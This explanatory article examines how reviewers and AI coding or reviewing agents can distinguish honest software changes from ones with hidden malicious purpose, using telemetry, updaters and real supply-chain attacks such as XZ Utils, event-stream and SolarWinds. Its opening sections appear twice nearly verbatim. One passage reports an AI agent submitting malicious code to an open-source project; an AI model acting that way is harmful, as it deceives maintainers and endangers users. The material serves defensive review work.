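# Telling legitimate software changes from malicious ones that look the same

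## What does it mean for a software change to have a hidden purpose?

Developers keep changing programs after people start using them, to fix bugs, add features, or keep up with new versions of other software the programs rely on. A change request is any proposal to alter a program, either a written task for someone else or finished code submitted for approval. Most are what they appear to be, but a few have a hidden purpose. In those cases, the change does what its description promises but also does something the people accepting it would refuse if they knew, such as copying users' files to a stranger's server.

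AI systems now write a large share of software changes and review some of them. Their ability to tell an honest change from a dishonest one that looks the same depends first on the information they are given and on what "purpose" means for a piece of code.

### From ticket to release

Suppose a photo editor sometimes crashes, and a member of the team writes a ticket (a task for someone else to build) asking for the program to send its makers a short report when it fails. The developer who picks up the ticket sees its text, any discussion beneath it and the program's existing code. The developer can see only as much of the requester's reasons for wanting the feature as the requester chose to write down.

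The developer works on a separate copy of the code, called a branch, and saves the work in steps called commits. The lines added and removed make up the diff. The developer then offers the finished code to the project in a pull request, which includes a description. On GitHub, which hosts much of the world's code, reviewers get the description and comments, the commit history, the automated test results and the diff, according to GitHub's *About pull requests*. A maintainer, someone with authority to accept changes, reads as much of this as they choose and then merges the code into the project or rejects it. If the ticket is in a company's private tracker, an outside reviewer may know the reason for the change only from the author's summary.

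After the merge, a build system turns the source code into a release, the packaged version that users install. Users see how the program behaves and perhaps a few lines of release notes. *Supply chain threats*, part of the SLSA security standard for software production, lists the build as a separate risk from authoring and review, because an attacker who controls the build can put things into a release that no reviewer saw in the source. In the 2024 compromise of the compression library XZ Utils, the released archives differed from the public code, so reading every line of every diff would not have revealed the difference.

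### Two positions for an AI agent

An AI agent can be involved at two stages of this process. A coding agent receives the request and must decide whether to build what the requester wants, while a reviewing agent receives a diff and a description and must decide whether the project should accept the change.

Agents already commonly write and review software changes. More than 40% of the pull requests on GitHub in September 2026 began with an agent's draft, up from 17% in March, according to GitHub figures reported in EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). Review by agents is less widespread. In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) identified 2.8 million agent-written pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026 and found an AI review on 248,641 of them, or 8.8%. In most of those cases, the same product wrote and reviewed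 the code. The count is a lower bound because it covers only agents that leave a recognisable signature. People may also have reviewed the same changes.

How often a person looks at a change is harder to establish. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular projects and found that 61% had no recorded review and another 23% had been reviewed only by agents. About 16% had a recorded review involving a person. The study counts only what GitHub records, so it misses cases where a maintainer read the code and merged it without comment.

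## What does it mean for a software change to have a hidden purpose?

Developers keep changing programs after people start to use them, to fix faults, add features, or keep up with new versions of other programs that theirs rely on. A change request is any proposal to alter a program, whether a written task for someone else to carry out or finished code offered for acceptance. Most change requests are what they appear to be, but a few have a hidden purpose. A change with a hidden purpose does what its description promises, but also does something that the people accepting it would refuse if they knew, such as copying users' files to a stranger's server.

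AI systems now write a large share of software changes and review some of them. How well they can tell an honest change from a dishonest one that looks the same depends first on what information they are given and on what "purpose" means for a piece of code.

### From ticket to release

Suppose a photo editor sometimes crashes, and a member of the team writes a ticket asking another developer to make the program send its makers a short report when it does. The developer who picks up the ticket can see its text, any discussion beneath it and the program's existing code, but knows only the reasons for the feature that the requester chose to write down.

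The developer works on a separate copy of the code, called a branch, and saves the work in steps called commits. The lines added and removed make up the diff. The developer then opens a pull request, which offers the finished code to the project with a description. On GitHub, a site that hosts code for many projects, reviewers can see the description, comments, commit history, automated test results and diff, according to GitHub's *About pull requests*. A maintainer, someone with authority to accept changes, reads as much of this as they see fit and then merges the code into the project or rejects it. If the ticket is in a company's private tracker, an outside reviewer may know the reason for the change only from the author's summary.

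After the merge, a build system turns the source code into a release, the packaged version that users install. Users see how the program behaves and perhaps a few lines of release notes. SLSA's *Supply chain threats*, part of a security standard for software production, lists the build as a separate point of risk from authoring and review. An attacker who controls the build can put things into a release that no reviewer saw in the source. In the 2024 compromise of the compression library XZ Utils, for instance, the released archives differed from the public code.

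### Two positions for an AI agent

An AI agent can take part in this process by writing the change or by reviewing it. A coding agent receives the request and must decide whether to build what the requester wants. A reviewing agent receives a diff and a description and must decide whether the project should accept the change.

Agents already both write and review code. More than 40% of the pull requests on GitHub in September 2026 began with an agent's draft, up from 17% in March, according to GitHub figures in EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). Review by agents is less common. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) identified 2.8 million agent-written pull requests in data running to April 2026 and found an AI review on 248,641 of them, or 8.8%. In most of those cases, the same product wrote and reviewed the code.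 The count is a lower bound because it covers only agents that leave a recognisable signature. People may also have reviewed the same changes.

It is harder to establish how often a person reviews a change. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) covers 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular projects. About 61% had no recorded review and another 23% were reviewed only by agents, leaving about 16% with any recorded human involvement in review. These figures would miss a maintainer who read the code and merged it without comment. The trend is also unclear. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that, among public repositories with agent-written pull requests, the share that merged all of them unreviewed fell from 34% in May 2025 to 13% in February 2026. But the analytics vendor Faros AI, whose figures appear in *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026),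 compared organisations' periods of lowest and highest AI use and found a 31.3% rise in pull requests merged without any review. The two samples differ, so both findings may be right.

The two positions offer different evidence:

| Evidence | Coding agent, deciding whether to build | Reviewing agent, deciding whether to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Code | The existing program; the change does not exist yet | The diff, line by line |
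| Stated reason | The ticket, and the requester's answers to any questions | The description, commit messages and discussion |
| Surrounding project | Existing code and documents, where the agent has access | The same, including how the change fits in |
| Requester's record | Whatever the ticket system or the agent's operator passes on | The contributor's account and past changes |
| Behaviour when run | Nothing until the agent has written something it can run | Automated test results, or a trial run in isolation |

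A deceptive ticket also separates writing the code from intending the harm. A coding agent that builds the photo editor's crash reporter may have no aim beyond completing the task, while the person who wrote the ticket wants the reports for something else. Existing tests don't fit this situation well. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (Young and Moody, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of test that other writers often conflate. Refusal tests measure whether a model declines to write malicious code, mostly using requests that state the malicious aim openly. Vulnerability tests measure whether a model leaves exploitable flaws in code it writes for ordinary requests. A ticket with a hidden purpose is worded like the ordinary requests in vulnerability tests, but the harm is deliberate, as in refusal tests.

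### Intent, accident and deniability

Intent is the purpose that a change serves for the person who wants it made, as distinct from what the code can do and what damage it causes. The purpose is hidden when that person conceals it from people whose agreement the change needs, who may be the maintainers, the users or both. SLSA's *Threats & mitigations* defines a threat to source integrity as a change that "does not reflect the intent of the software producer". That definition does not cover a company that deliberately builds data theft into its own product, because the change reflects the company's intent even though it deceives customers.

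It is easy to confuse accidental vulnerabilities, deliberate vulnerabilities, backdoors, and features that the makers disclose but users dislike. An accidental vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can exploit and that nobody meant to create. A backdoor is a deliberately built, undisclosed way to gain access or control. A deliberate vulnerability can look exactly like an accidental one; GitHub's security report, *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021), uses the word "bugdoor" for a backdoor disguised as a hard-to-spot bug.

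The CVE system, the standard public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, does not distinguish accidental vulnerabilities from deliberate ones, as *Vulnerability Abundance* (2026) points out. The difference hardly matters to someone installing the repair, but it is important to a maintainer deciding whether to trust the same contributor again.

In *Backdoors*, Thomas and Francillon (2018) tried to make the distinction exact. They model a system as a finite state machine θ = (S, i, F, Σ, δ), where S is the set of states the system can be in, i the starting state, F the final states, Σ the conditions that cause a move between states, and δ : S × Σ → S the function that gives the next state. One product has several such machines. The developer's machine is the system as its builder conceives it, the actual machine is what the product does, and the expected machine is what the user believes it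 does. An analyst who takes the product apart arrives at a fourth, the expected machine plus whatever the analysis turned up.

A backdoor, on this account, is an intentional construct that undermines the security a user expects by opening access to protected functions or information. It has four parts. In a router with a secret maintenance password, the login form is the input source, a match with the secret password is the trigger, the step around the normal check is the payload, and control of the router is the privileged state. Thomas and Francillon then classify what an analyst finds by where it appears:

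| What the analyst finds | In the developer's machine? | In the actual machine? | In the user's expected machine? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary privileged access | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Intentional backdoor | Yes | Yes | No |
| Deniable backdoor | Cannot be settled | Yes | No |
| Accidental vulnerability | No | Yes | No |

The bottom three rows differ only in the developer's column, which nobody can read directly off the product. Thomas and Francillon infer the developer's intent where they can. If the code spells out the path from trigger to payload, they count the backdoor as intentional, since nobody writes a check for a secret password by mistake. If the path runs through a bug, they hold that a deniable backdoor is technically indistinguishable from an accident, so an investigator has to look outside the code. Version logs may show who added the flaw and when, as they did after a failed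 attempt to plant a backdoor in the Linux kernel in 2003. Comparing successive versions may reveal a change with no legitimate reason behind it. GitHub's report also uses outside indicators, the most blatant being an attacker's takeover of an account that can change the code. Thomas and Francillon concede that such methods rest on human intuition and do not prove intent.

They broke down eleven real backdoors this way and found none of them deniable. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because all eleven had already been recognised as backdoors, and a well-made deniable one would more likely be recorded as an ordinary bug.

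A second difficulty is that an explicit path in their scheme shows that someone wrote the mechanism deliberately, but not why. Manufacturers often describe such mechanisms as leftover debugging tools or as a route for configuration updates, and sometimes that may be true. Zdziarski's *Backdoor* (2016) proposes a test that puts more weight on what the maker told the computer's owner. Under this test, a mechanism is a backdoor only if it subverts the purposes disclosed to the owner, runs without the owner's consent and is controlled by someone whose control the maker did not disclose. He applies the test to a diagnostic service on Apple's iPhones that bypassed the encryption of users' backups. Users had not agreed to the service and could not switch it off, and in his view it also met the condition about undisclosed control. He leaves the question of intent open, saying the service could have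 been a backdoor for engineers or a badly designed diagnostic tool.

An unpopular feature does not have a hidden purpose if its developer discloses what it does. In a notice on the page of *Agent-driven development in Copilot Applied Science*, GitHub tells customers on some plans of Copilot, its coding assistant, that it will train its models on their inputs, outputs and code snippets unless they opt out. Many programmers may object, but GitHub has disclosed the practice. A disclosed feature can still be harmful. Zdziarski considers an openly declared power for a government to install spyware through updates to be worse than a backdoor. His definition of a backdoor also excludes some plainly malicious code, such as a worm that carries out a fixed attack and that nobody can control afterwards, so a change can have a hidden purpose without containing a backdoor.

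### The capability–intent gap

Even code without bugs can serve either a legitimate or a malicious purpose. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) focuses on this problem in npm, the registry from which JavaScript programmers download ready-made packages of code. It defines capability as what a call to the operating system makes possible, and intent as the purpose the call serves. The capability–intent gap is the difference between the two. The line containing the call does not show this difference.

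The function `child_process.exec`, for example, has the computer run a command. A build script uses it to assemble a program, while an attacker uses it to open a reverse shell, a connection that gives an outsider control of the machine. Similarly, npm runs some scripts automatically when someone installs a package. Well-known development tools use these scripts for setup, and much of the malware uses them too.

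More context makes a change's purpose easier to judge. Reading a computer's name is ambiguous by itself, but Guo and colleagues regard a chain that reads the name, packages it and sends it over the web as unambiguous evidence of intent. That seems too strong as a general rule. In a package for formatting dates, such a chain would be damning. In the photo editor's crash reporter, it could be the feature the ticket described, and a reviewer would still need to know what else goes into the report, who receives it and whether users agreed.

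Designers of detection tools have to decide how much evidence of malicious intent to require before flagging code. A tool that flags every call capable of harm will catch most attacks but overwhelm its users with false alarms, while one that requires strong proof of intent will miss attacks. The tools that Guo and colleagues tested caught between 44% and 99% of the malicious packages.

### Counting a detector's mistakes

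Suppose a project receives 100 changes, 10 of them malicious, and a detector flags 17: 8 of the malicious ones and 9 of the 90 legitimate ones.

- Recall is the share of malicious changes that the detector catches: 8 of 10, or 80%.
- The false positive rate is the share of legitimate changes that it wrongly flags: 9 of 90, or 10%.
- Precision is the share of flagged changes that really are malicious: 8 of 17, or 47%.

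Researchers often combine recall and precision into a single number, the F1 score, which is twice their product divided by their sum. Here it is 59%.

Precision depends heavily on how rare malicious changes are. Suppose the same detector checks 1,000 changes, including the same 10 malicious ones. It still catches 8, but it now also flags 99 of the 990 legitimate changes, so precision drops to about 7%. A maintainer would work through roughly a dozen false alarms for each malicious change found. This matters when reading published results because test collections tend to contain a much larger share of malware than a working project encounters. Guo and colleagues used 6,420 malicious packages and 7,288 benign ones. They regard their precision figures as conservative because they chose benign packages from among the most downloaded, which set off more false alarms than packages picked at random.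 However, the near-even mix raises precision, and for a project where nearly every change is legitimate, that effect is probably larger.

All these measures also require someone to decide beforehand which items are malicious. In Guo and colleagues' study, three specialists examined 7,787 packages that earlier collections or security advisories had listed as malware. They kept the label only if at least two of them saw a recognisable malicious action in the package, and they removed 1,367 packages, more than a sixth of the list.

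## What separates telemetry and auto-updaters from data theft and backdoors?

Telemetry sends a program's makers data about its use or failures, and auto-updaters fetch and install new versions without the user doing it by hand. Guo and colleagues identify malware by a recognisable malicious action, but that test is hard to apply to these features because their operations are nearly the same as those in data theft and remote control. The legitimate features differ from the attacks mostly in what the user agreed to, where the data goes and who can use the update channel.

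### The operations they share

Telemetry collects data about a program, stores it and sends it to the program's makers. The photo editor from the earlier example might count how many times someone applies a filter. When it crashes, it might record the type of error and which part of the program was running. It saves this data to a file and uploads it later, because the computer may be offline or the program may be about to close. The upload usually includes the program's version and sometimes an identifier, so that the makers can tell ten crashes on one computer from one crash on each of ten computers. It also reveals the computer's internet address to the receiving server.

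Like telemetry, a program that steals documents collects, stores and sends data. Exfiltration means sending data out of a system, by any technique, without the consent of those entitled to control it.

An auto-updater checks a server for a newer version, downloads the file, verifies that it is genuine, installs it (often with administrator rights) and runs it. The rules Microsoft's security products use to classify software define a downloader as malware that downloads other malware, and a backdoor as malware that gives "malicious hackers" remote access and control. These definitions depend on what is downloaded and who has control, so an updater could fit either one if an attacker controlled its server.

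Verifying updates before installing them helps protect users from tampered files, but programs do this with varying rigour. A checksum is a short value computed from a file, which changes if the file changes. It catches damaged downloads, but an attacker who controls the server can replace both the file and its published checksum. A digital signature gives stronger protection. The makers keep a private key and use it to compute a signature s = Sign(private key, h(f)), where h(f) is a cryptographic checksum of the file f. The program already holds the matching public key, and it installs the file only if Verify(public key, h(f), s) succeeds. An attacker who controls the server then also needs the private key, or has to get malicious code into the file before the makers sign it.

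Groups that write rules about unwanted software noticed this overlap early. The Anti-Spyware Coalition, an alliance of software companies, security firms and consumer groups, published a glossary that Redmond magazine's *I Spy* (2006) excerpted. The glossary describes a "trickler" as automatic download software that works slowly in the background so users are less likely to notice, and a "zombie" as a system that someone has taken over with remote control software. In both entries, a neutral technology becomes objectionable because of how someone uses it. An older Microsoft text, copied in a forum post (Ink, in *MPC*), makes the same point about antivirus programs, which share technology with the software they remove.

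### Notice, consent and an off switch

The Coalition therefore based its definition on consent and control. According to The Register (2005), the final version covered technologies "deployed without appropriate user consent" or built in ways that impair users' control over changes that affect their privacy, security or experience of the computer, over the use of its resources (including which programs are on it), and over the collection and distribution of their personal information. Telemetry comes under the clause on personal information, and auto-updaters come under the one on installed programs. eWeek's *Coalition Publishes Spyware Guide* describes the accompanying list, which gave the underlying technology for each type of program and the reasons a user might not want it.

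The word "appropriate" is vague, but later rules are more specific. Microsoft requires software that stores or transmits a user's data or activities to give notice and get consent, and says it shouldn't include an option to hide that it is doing so. A reviewer can see a silent upload mode in the code, and it breaks the rule even if nobody has switched it on. Users must also be able to stop the software or withdraw its authorisation.

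Under Google's *Unwanted Software Policy*, a program should explain on screen, in plain language, what personal information it collects or transmits and why. Google considers this especially important when users wouldn't expect the program to collect anything. Google also asks that updates come with a clear notification and a real chance to review any significant change.

None of these rules determines whether a feature should be on by default. That question dominated the dispute over telemetry in Go, a programming language developed at Google. In February 2023 Russ Cox, then the project's technical lead, proposed that Go's own tools should count events such as the use of a particular option. The tools would keep the counts on the user's disk and upload them from a random sample of machines, without any user identifier. The project would publish the data and a list of what it collected. Few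 telemetry systems disclose as much, but many Go programmers objected because uploading would have been on by default. Cox changed the proposal to opt-in later that month. The version released with Go 1.23 in August 2024 keeps counts locally by default and uploads them only if the user opts in.

Opt-in telemetry can require more data from each participant than opt-out, because fewer people take part. To estimate the share of users who rely on a feature, a project needs about n = z²p(1 − p)/e² reports, where p is the true share, e is the margin of error, and z reflects how confident the project wants to be. For a margin of one percentage point at 99% confidence, with p at its worst case of one half, n is about 16,600, however many users there are. If the project makes a new estimate every week and 2 million machines take part, each has to report about once every 120 weeks. If only 50,000 people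 opt in, each has to report about once every three weeks, and they may not be typical users. The extra reporting still seems reasonable, since those people agreed to it, but a developer who prefers opt-out to avoid it isn't necessarily hiding something.

### What data, and who receives it

Consent is also a weak test when people click through whatever appears. Helen Nissenbaum's *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) instead judges a flow of information by the norms of its setting. In the later form of the theory, a flow has five parameters: the person the data is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the "transmission principle", the condition under which the data moves. A patient may properly tell a doctor about a diagnosis in confidence. If the doctor passes it to the patient's employer, that flow breaks the norms of medicine, even though the information and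 the patient are the same.

The argument over Audacity, a free audio editor, shows why the recipient matters. In May 2021, days after Muse Group announced it had taken over the project, a pull request proposed adding telemetry. It would have recorded sessions, errors, the effects and file formats people used, and the versions of the program and operating system. The feature was optional and off by default, so it seems to have met a requirement like Microsoft's for notice and consent. But the data would have gone through Google Analytics and Yandex Metrica, which are run by an American and a Russian search company. The proposal met fierce opposition, much of it about those two recipients.

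Within about ten days Muse dropped the plan. It kept error reports, which users could choose to send, and a check for new versions, and said it would host both itself. In Nissenbaum's terms, both the recipient and the type of information changed, since Muse would no longer collect statistics on everyday use. We therefore can't tell from this episode how people would have reacted if the original data had gone to Muse's own servers.

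A second dispute followed in July, when Audacity's new privacy notice listed data needed for law enforcement and litigation without saying what that data was. Some news outlets called the program spyware. Muse answered that the program collected very little, and rewrote the notice. The original notice covered more than the program collected, so a reviewer who read only the notice would have judged the code too harshly. A notice that covers less than the program collects is more dangerous, but in both cases the reviewer has to compare the notice with what the code sends.

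The type of data also has to fit the purpose. Google (2017), for example, tightened its rules for Android apps so that a crash report may not include the list of unrelated installed packages unless the app prominently discloses this and the user actively agrees. Such a list can reveal a person's bank, religion or health problems, and it is irrelevant to most crashes. Google's *Mobile Unwanted Software* policy also requires apps to transmit private information securely, so that others can't read it on the way.

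Many telemetry systems let their makers remotely change what the program collects, so the list of fields a reviewer approves in a ticket today may not match what the program sends next month. Go addresses this by distributing its collection list as a public, versioned package, recorded in the same log that Go uses to show that everyone has received identical code. The makers can still change the list, but they can't easily give one user a different list from everyone else without leaving evidence.

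### Who can push an update

An updater needs more scrutiny than telemetry because it can install any code its operator sends. The most important questions for a reviewer are who has the authority to publish an update and how the program confirms that an update came from them.

Until version 8.8.9 in late 2025, the updater for Notepad++, a popular text editor for Windows, did not cryptographically verify the installers it downloaded or the information that specified what to download, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-15556*. Attackers compromised the company that hosted the project's website and sent some users to malicious servers when their copies checked for updates. WASOC (2026), the security operations centre of Western Australia's government, relayed a report attributing the campaign to a Chinese state-linked group known as Lotus Blossom. Notepad++ estimated that the compromise lasted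 from June to 2 December 2025, although one expert estimated that the attack itself ended on 10 November.

Notepad++ added the missing check in version 8.8.9, which verifies the installer's signature and certificate and aborts the update if verification fails. The project also began signing the server's instructions about what to download. The earlier updater did what its developers said it did, and they meant no harm, but a reviewer who asked how it authenticated updates would have found a serious vulnerability.

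Attackers found a similar gap in software from AOMEI, which makes a backup program for Windows. Google's *Investigating Ephemeral Supply Chain Tampering* (2026) describes repeated tampering with AOMEI's servers between April and July 2026. Each time, the authentic files returned after only five to ten minutes, so anyone who inspected the servers at another moment would have found nothing wrong. Santharam, Praveen Kumar D and Somasundaram (2026), in *AOMEI Backupper supply-chain compromise*, traced one route to the part of the program that displays promotions. AOMEI's software did not authenticate the configuration files for this feature, so attackers could direct it to a package that installed malicious code alongside Radmin, a commercial remote-administration tool.

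If a component fetches something from a server and the computer ends up running it, a reviewer should ask the same questions about it as about an updater, whatever the component is called. The case also shows how much users depend on the operator after release. ManageEngine, the company where Santharam and colleagues work, warned AOMEI in June, and AOMEI at first suspected that someone was intercepting its updates in transit. The attackers struck at least twice more after the warning. By 20 October, AOMEI had still not identified or notified the infected customers, according to Martin and Greig (2026), in *AOMEI yet to notify customers after hackers hijacked its software updates*.

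Attackers sometimes gain the authority to publish a vendor's updates. OPSSHIELD's *cPGuard security advisory* (2026) reports that on 2 November 2026 an attacker used compromised credentials to put fake versions of cPGuard, a security program for web-hosting servers, into the company's update channel. About 2,950 servers installed the fake update in just over 70 minutes and ran it as root, the account with unrestricted control, according to Zorz's *Poisoned cPGuard update hits thousands of web hosting servers* (2026). The update was a short script that collected password hashes, remote login keys, cloud storage keys and the administrator's command history, and installed a backdoor.

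The script uploaded the stolen data to OPSSHIELD's licensing server, and the attacker later retrieved some of it from there. The upload would have passed a check on the recipient, because the server belonged to the vendor, but failed a check on the type of data. A security program may need to read almost every file on a server, but it's hard to think of a reason for it to send away the administrator's command history. OPSSHIELD then used the same update channel to deliver the repair, so removing auto-updaters altogether would be a poor defense against attacks like this one.

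Google's policy asks for a valid code signature from an authority that identifies the publisher. SolarWinds would have met that requirement in 2020 while distributing a backdoor in updates to Orion, its product for monitoring and managing organisations' networks. FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020) reports that several malicious updates on the company's own update site carried its genuine digital signature, dated between March and May of that year. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, noted that administrators commonly give Orion sweeping privileges, which made it a valuable target. The signatures correctly identified SolarWinds as the publisher, but the company didn't know that the updates it signed contained a backdoor.

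### Whether the program does what its description says

The SolarWinds backdoor also imitated telemetry. FireEye found that it disguised its network traffic as that of the Orion Improvement Program, Orion's legitimate usage-reporting scheme. An administrator who noticed the traffic could easily have mistaken it for ordinary usage reports.

Two of the earlier questions still separate the real scheme from the imitation. The malicious traffic went to servers that didn't belong to SolarWinds, and the program acted on their replies, which could make it transfer files, run programs and disable services. Usage reporting only has to send data, and at most the server needs to confirm that a report arrived or supply an updated list of what to count. The most useful question to ask about a telemetry feature may be what the program does with the server's reply, because a reviewer can find the answer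 in the code without relying on anyone's stated reasons. The question isn't decisive, because some honest programs fetch settings in the same exchange, and a reviewer then has to check how much those settings can change.

Published rules also treat some kinds of concealment as warning signs in themselves. Google's policy lists hiding a program's behaviour and behaving differently in a virtual machine, which analysts often use to watch suspicious software safely. Microsoft classifies programs that try to avoid detection by security products as evasion software. The SolarWinds backdoor searched for security products before it tried to contact the attackers' servers. Legitimate telemetry has little reason to search for them, though an antivirus program may look for rival products to avoid conflicts.

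These questions would probably not have helped someone reviewing changes to Orion's source code. CrowdStrike, a security firm that investigated the build system, reported in January 2021 that the attackers had inserted the backdoor while the software was being built. The evidence was in the finished release and its behaviour on the network.

### Two requests for a crash reporter

Suppose two teams each ask for a crash reporter for a photo editor. Both versions detect a crash, gather details, save them in a file and upload it when there is a connection. Perhaps nine-tenths of the code would be the same, and the table compares the rest.

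| What a reviewer should ask | First request | Second request |
|---|---|---|
| What goes into the report? | Error type, program and system versions, the part of the program that failed | The same, plus a list of other installed programs and the names of recent files |
| Does fixing crashes require it? | The team can say what each item is for | Nobody has explained the additions |
| Who receives it? | The makers' own server, named in the privacy notice | An outside address with no named owner |
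| What does the user see? | The report itself, with a choice to send it or not | Nothing |
| Can the user turn it off? | Yes, in the settings | No |
| When does the program send data? | After a crash | After a crash, and also every day |
| What does the program do with the reply? | Notes that the report arrived | Reads instructions from it |

Several suspicious features of the second request could have innocent explanations. Other installed programs sometimes crash a photo editor, for instance when an add-on conflicts with it, and Google's 2017 rule would allow the list with prominent disclosure and consent. The outside address might belong to a crash-reporting company that the team pays. The daily upload might be a count of users that somebody added to the same ticket to save time. A reviewer can ask about each feature and check the answers against a contract, a privacy notice or a bug that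 the extra data would have helped to fix.

Some of these answers matter more than others. An attacker can easily add a notice or an off switch, and most users will never open the settings. Leaving out the file names, or sending the report only to a server that the makers control, limits the harm the feature can do, regardless of anyone's intent. If the second team agrees to collect only what the first team collects and to ignore instructions in the reply, the reviewer doesn't need to know as much about its motives. If the team insists on the extra data but won't explain why, the reviewer has a reason for suspicion that the code alone didn't provide.

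The first request might not be safe either. "The part of the program that failed" might mean the name of a function or a copy of the program's memory, which could contain the photograph the user was editing. A reviewer has to check what the code puts in that field, while a coding agent working from the ticket has to settle what the field will contain.

### Where the criteria fail

Openly disclosed features can still be abusive. Some monitoring programs show the buyer exactly what they record and give the buyer full control over it, but the buyer is a jealous partner who installs the program on someone else's phone. A rule about "user consent" is ambiguous here because the person who installs the software isn't the person it watches. Contextual integrity works better because it treats the data's subject and its sender as separate parameters. Consent can also be a formality. An employee who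 must accept monitoring to keep a job, or a customer who must agree to unlimited collection to open files they already own, is notified but has little choice.

One weakness of contextual integrity is that people disagree about the norms. The Go proposal involved no secret data, hidden recipient or personal identifier, yet experienced programmers disagreed about whether it was acceptable to turn it on without asking. Judging by existing norms also favours existing practice. Nissenbaum allows that a new flow of information may be justified if it serves the purposes of its setting better than the old one, but someone has to make that argument, and a reviewer who has only a diff and two paragraphs of description is poorly placed to judge it.

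Some good software also fails the criteria. Google asks programs to notify users of updates, but silent updates have security benefits. *Why Silent Updates Boost Security* (2009), by Thomas Duebendorfer and Stefan Frei, compared four web browsers and found that Chrome's silent updates were the most effective at moving users to the newest version. Duebendorfer worked for Google, which makes Chrome, but the result is plausible because people often put off updates when asked. Waiting for each user to approve a security fix may leave more people exposed than installing it without approval. Failing one of the published criteria is therefore a reason to question or change a feature, but only weak evidence of malicious intent.

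Finally, a feature may keep running for years after a reviewer has judged it. Time4Popcorn was a version of the film-streaming program Popcorn Time that its makers abandoned. *Dead Popcorn Time Updater Put Millions of Computers at Risk of Takeover* (Arghire, 2026) reports that its updater kept starting up with people's computers, requesting code from its old web domain and running whatever code it received with full privileges. Whoever controlled the domain could have taken over those machines without changing the program. The security firm Eye Security used the updater to send more than 2 million updates that disabled it, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Push Over 2 Million Updates to Remotely Disable Popcorn Time Updater* (2026).

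## What did real malicious changes look like, and who noticed them?

The reviewer of the hypothetical suspicious crash reporter had most of the relevant evidence. Reviewers in real cases have often had less. The attackers who compromised event-stream and XZ Utils first gained the authority to publish code, so they didn't need anyone's approval for the malicious part. Reviewers did have a chance to judge the faulty patches that University of Minnesota researchers submitted to the Linux kernel in 2020, and the malicious code that an AI agent submitted to a small open-source project in July 2026.

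### A package handed to a stranger

event-stream is a package that helps JavaScript programs process data as it arrives. In 2018 programmers downloaded it about two million times a week, mostly because other packages relied on it. Its author, Dominic Tarr, hadn't used it for years. When a stranger with the username right9ctrl emailed to offer help maintaining it, Tarr handed over the right to publish new versions. Open-source authors often pass on projects they have lost interest in, since otherwise nobody may fix the bugs.

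right9ctrl made some harmless changes and then, on 9 September 2018, released a version that relied on another package, flatmap-stream, for a small new function. Anyone reading that diff would have seen one more name on the list of packages event-stream needed. flatmap-stream was harmless at the time. Its malicious version appeared on 5 October, and npm then delivered it automatically to people making a fresh installation of the September release of event-stream. By then right9ctrl had already published a newer event-stream that didn't use flatmap-stream at all, so the latest code looked clean.

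The malicious code was in the flatmap-stream package on npm but not in its public source. It targeted Copay, a Bitcoin wallet made by BitPay. If Copay's developers built their app with the infected package, the app would steal the keys of customers with large balances. On almost every other computer the code did nothing, so ordinary use and automated tests didn't reveal it.

An unrelated software update exposed the attack. In late October a new version of Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside web browsers, began printing a warning whenever a program used a certain outdated encryption function, as the malicious code did. Developers who ran nodemon, a popular tool that relied on event-stream, saw the warning, and one of them reported it as an ordinary bug. About three weeks later Ayrton Sparling, a student at California State University, Fullerton, traced the problem to flatmap-stream and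 posted the finding on event-stream's page. BitPay found that several released versions of Copay contained the code and told customers to move their money to new wallets.

A close reading of the September diff would not have revealed an attack, because the malicious code did not exist yet. A careful reviewer could reasonably have asked why such a widely used package needed an obscure new one for a few lines of work, but JavaScript packages often rely on small packages by unknown authors, and an honest developer might have made the same choice. To catch the attack, someone had to look at the new package again in October, and its maintainers had no reason to ask event-stream's users to approve its changes.

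### Two years of useful work

The XZ Utils attacker was more patient. XZ compresses files, and most Linux systems include it. For years a volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it largely alone. An account named Jia Tan sent the project a small first patch in October 2021 and kept contributing useful work. During 2022 other accounts, with no history in the project, complained on its mailing list that Collin was too slow and should bring in another maintainer. Collin answered that long-term mental health problems limited what he could do, that XZ was an unpaid hobby, and that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role. Jia Tan first added code directly to the project at the end of that year, according to Russ Cox's reconstruction of these events in *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024). By March 2023 Jia Tan was publishing releases.

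Investigators suspect that whoever ran the Jia Tan account also ran the accounts that complained. Nobody has publicly established who that was, but some security researchers suspect a state intelligence service because of the patience and skill involved.

The backdoor went into version 5.6.0 in February 2024. The part visible in the public code was new test data. A compression library needs odd and damaged files for testing, and a person can't tell what compressed data contains by looking at it. The instructions for using the hidden contents were in a modified build script that Jia Tan included only in the release archives. Projects like XZ normally ship archives with some generated files that aren't in the public code, so the extra script wasn't suspicious in itself. On affected systems, the backdoor let the holder of a secret key control the machine through OpenSSH, the program administrators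 use to log in to computers remotely.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the database PostgreSQL, found the XZ backdoor while measuring database performance on a test version of Debian, a Linux system. He needed the machine to be otherwise idle, and noticed that failed remote logins were using a surprising amount of processor time. Logins were also taking about 0.8 seconds instead of about 0.3. He remembered an odd error from a memory-checking tool a few weeks earlier, and traced both problems to XZ. He published his findings on 29 March 2024, about five weeks after the backdoored version was released. Freund later said that the discovery had required many coincidences.

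Other capable people had seen one of the same symptoms. Richard Jones, an engineer at Red Hat, wrote afterwards that Jia Tan had spent weeks urging him to include the new version in Fedora, another Linux system, and that the two had worked together on the memory-checker errors. The backdoor was causing those errors, but Jones was dealing with a helpful maintainer who offered a technical explanation and a fix, so he seems to have had little reason to suspect sabotage.

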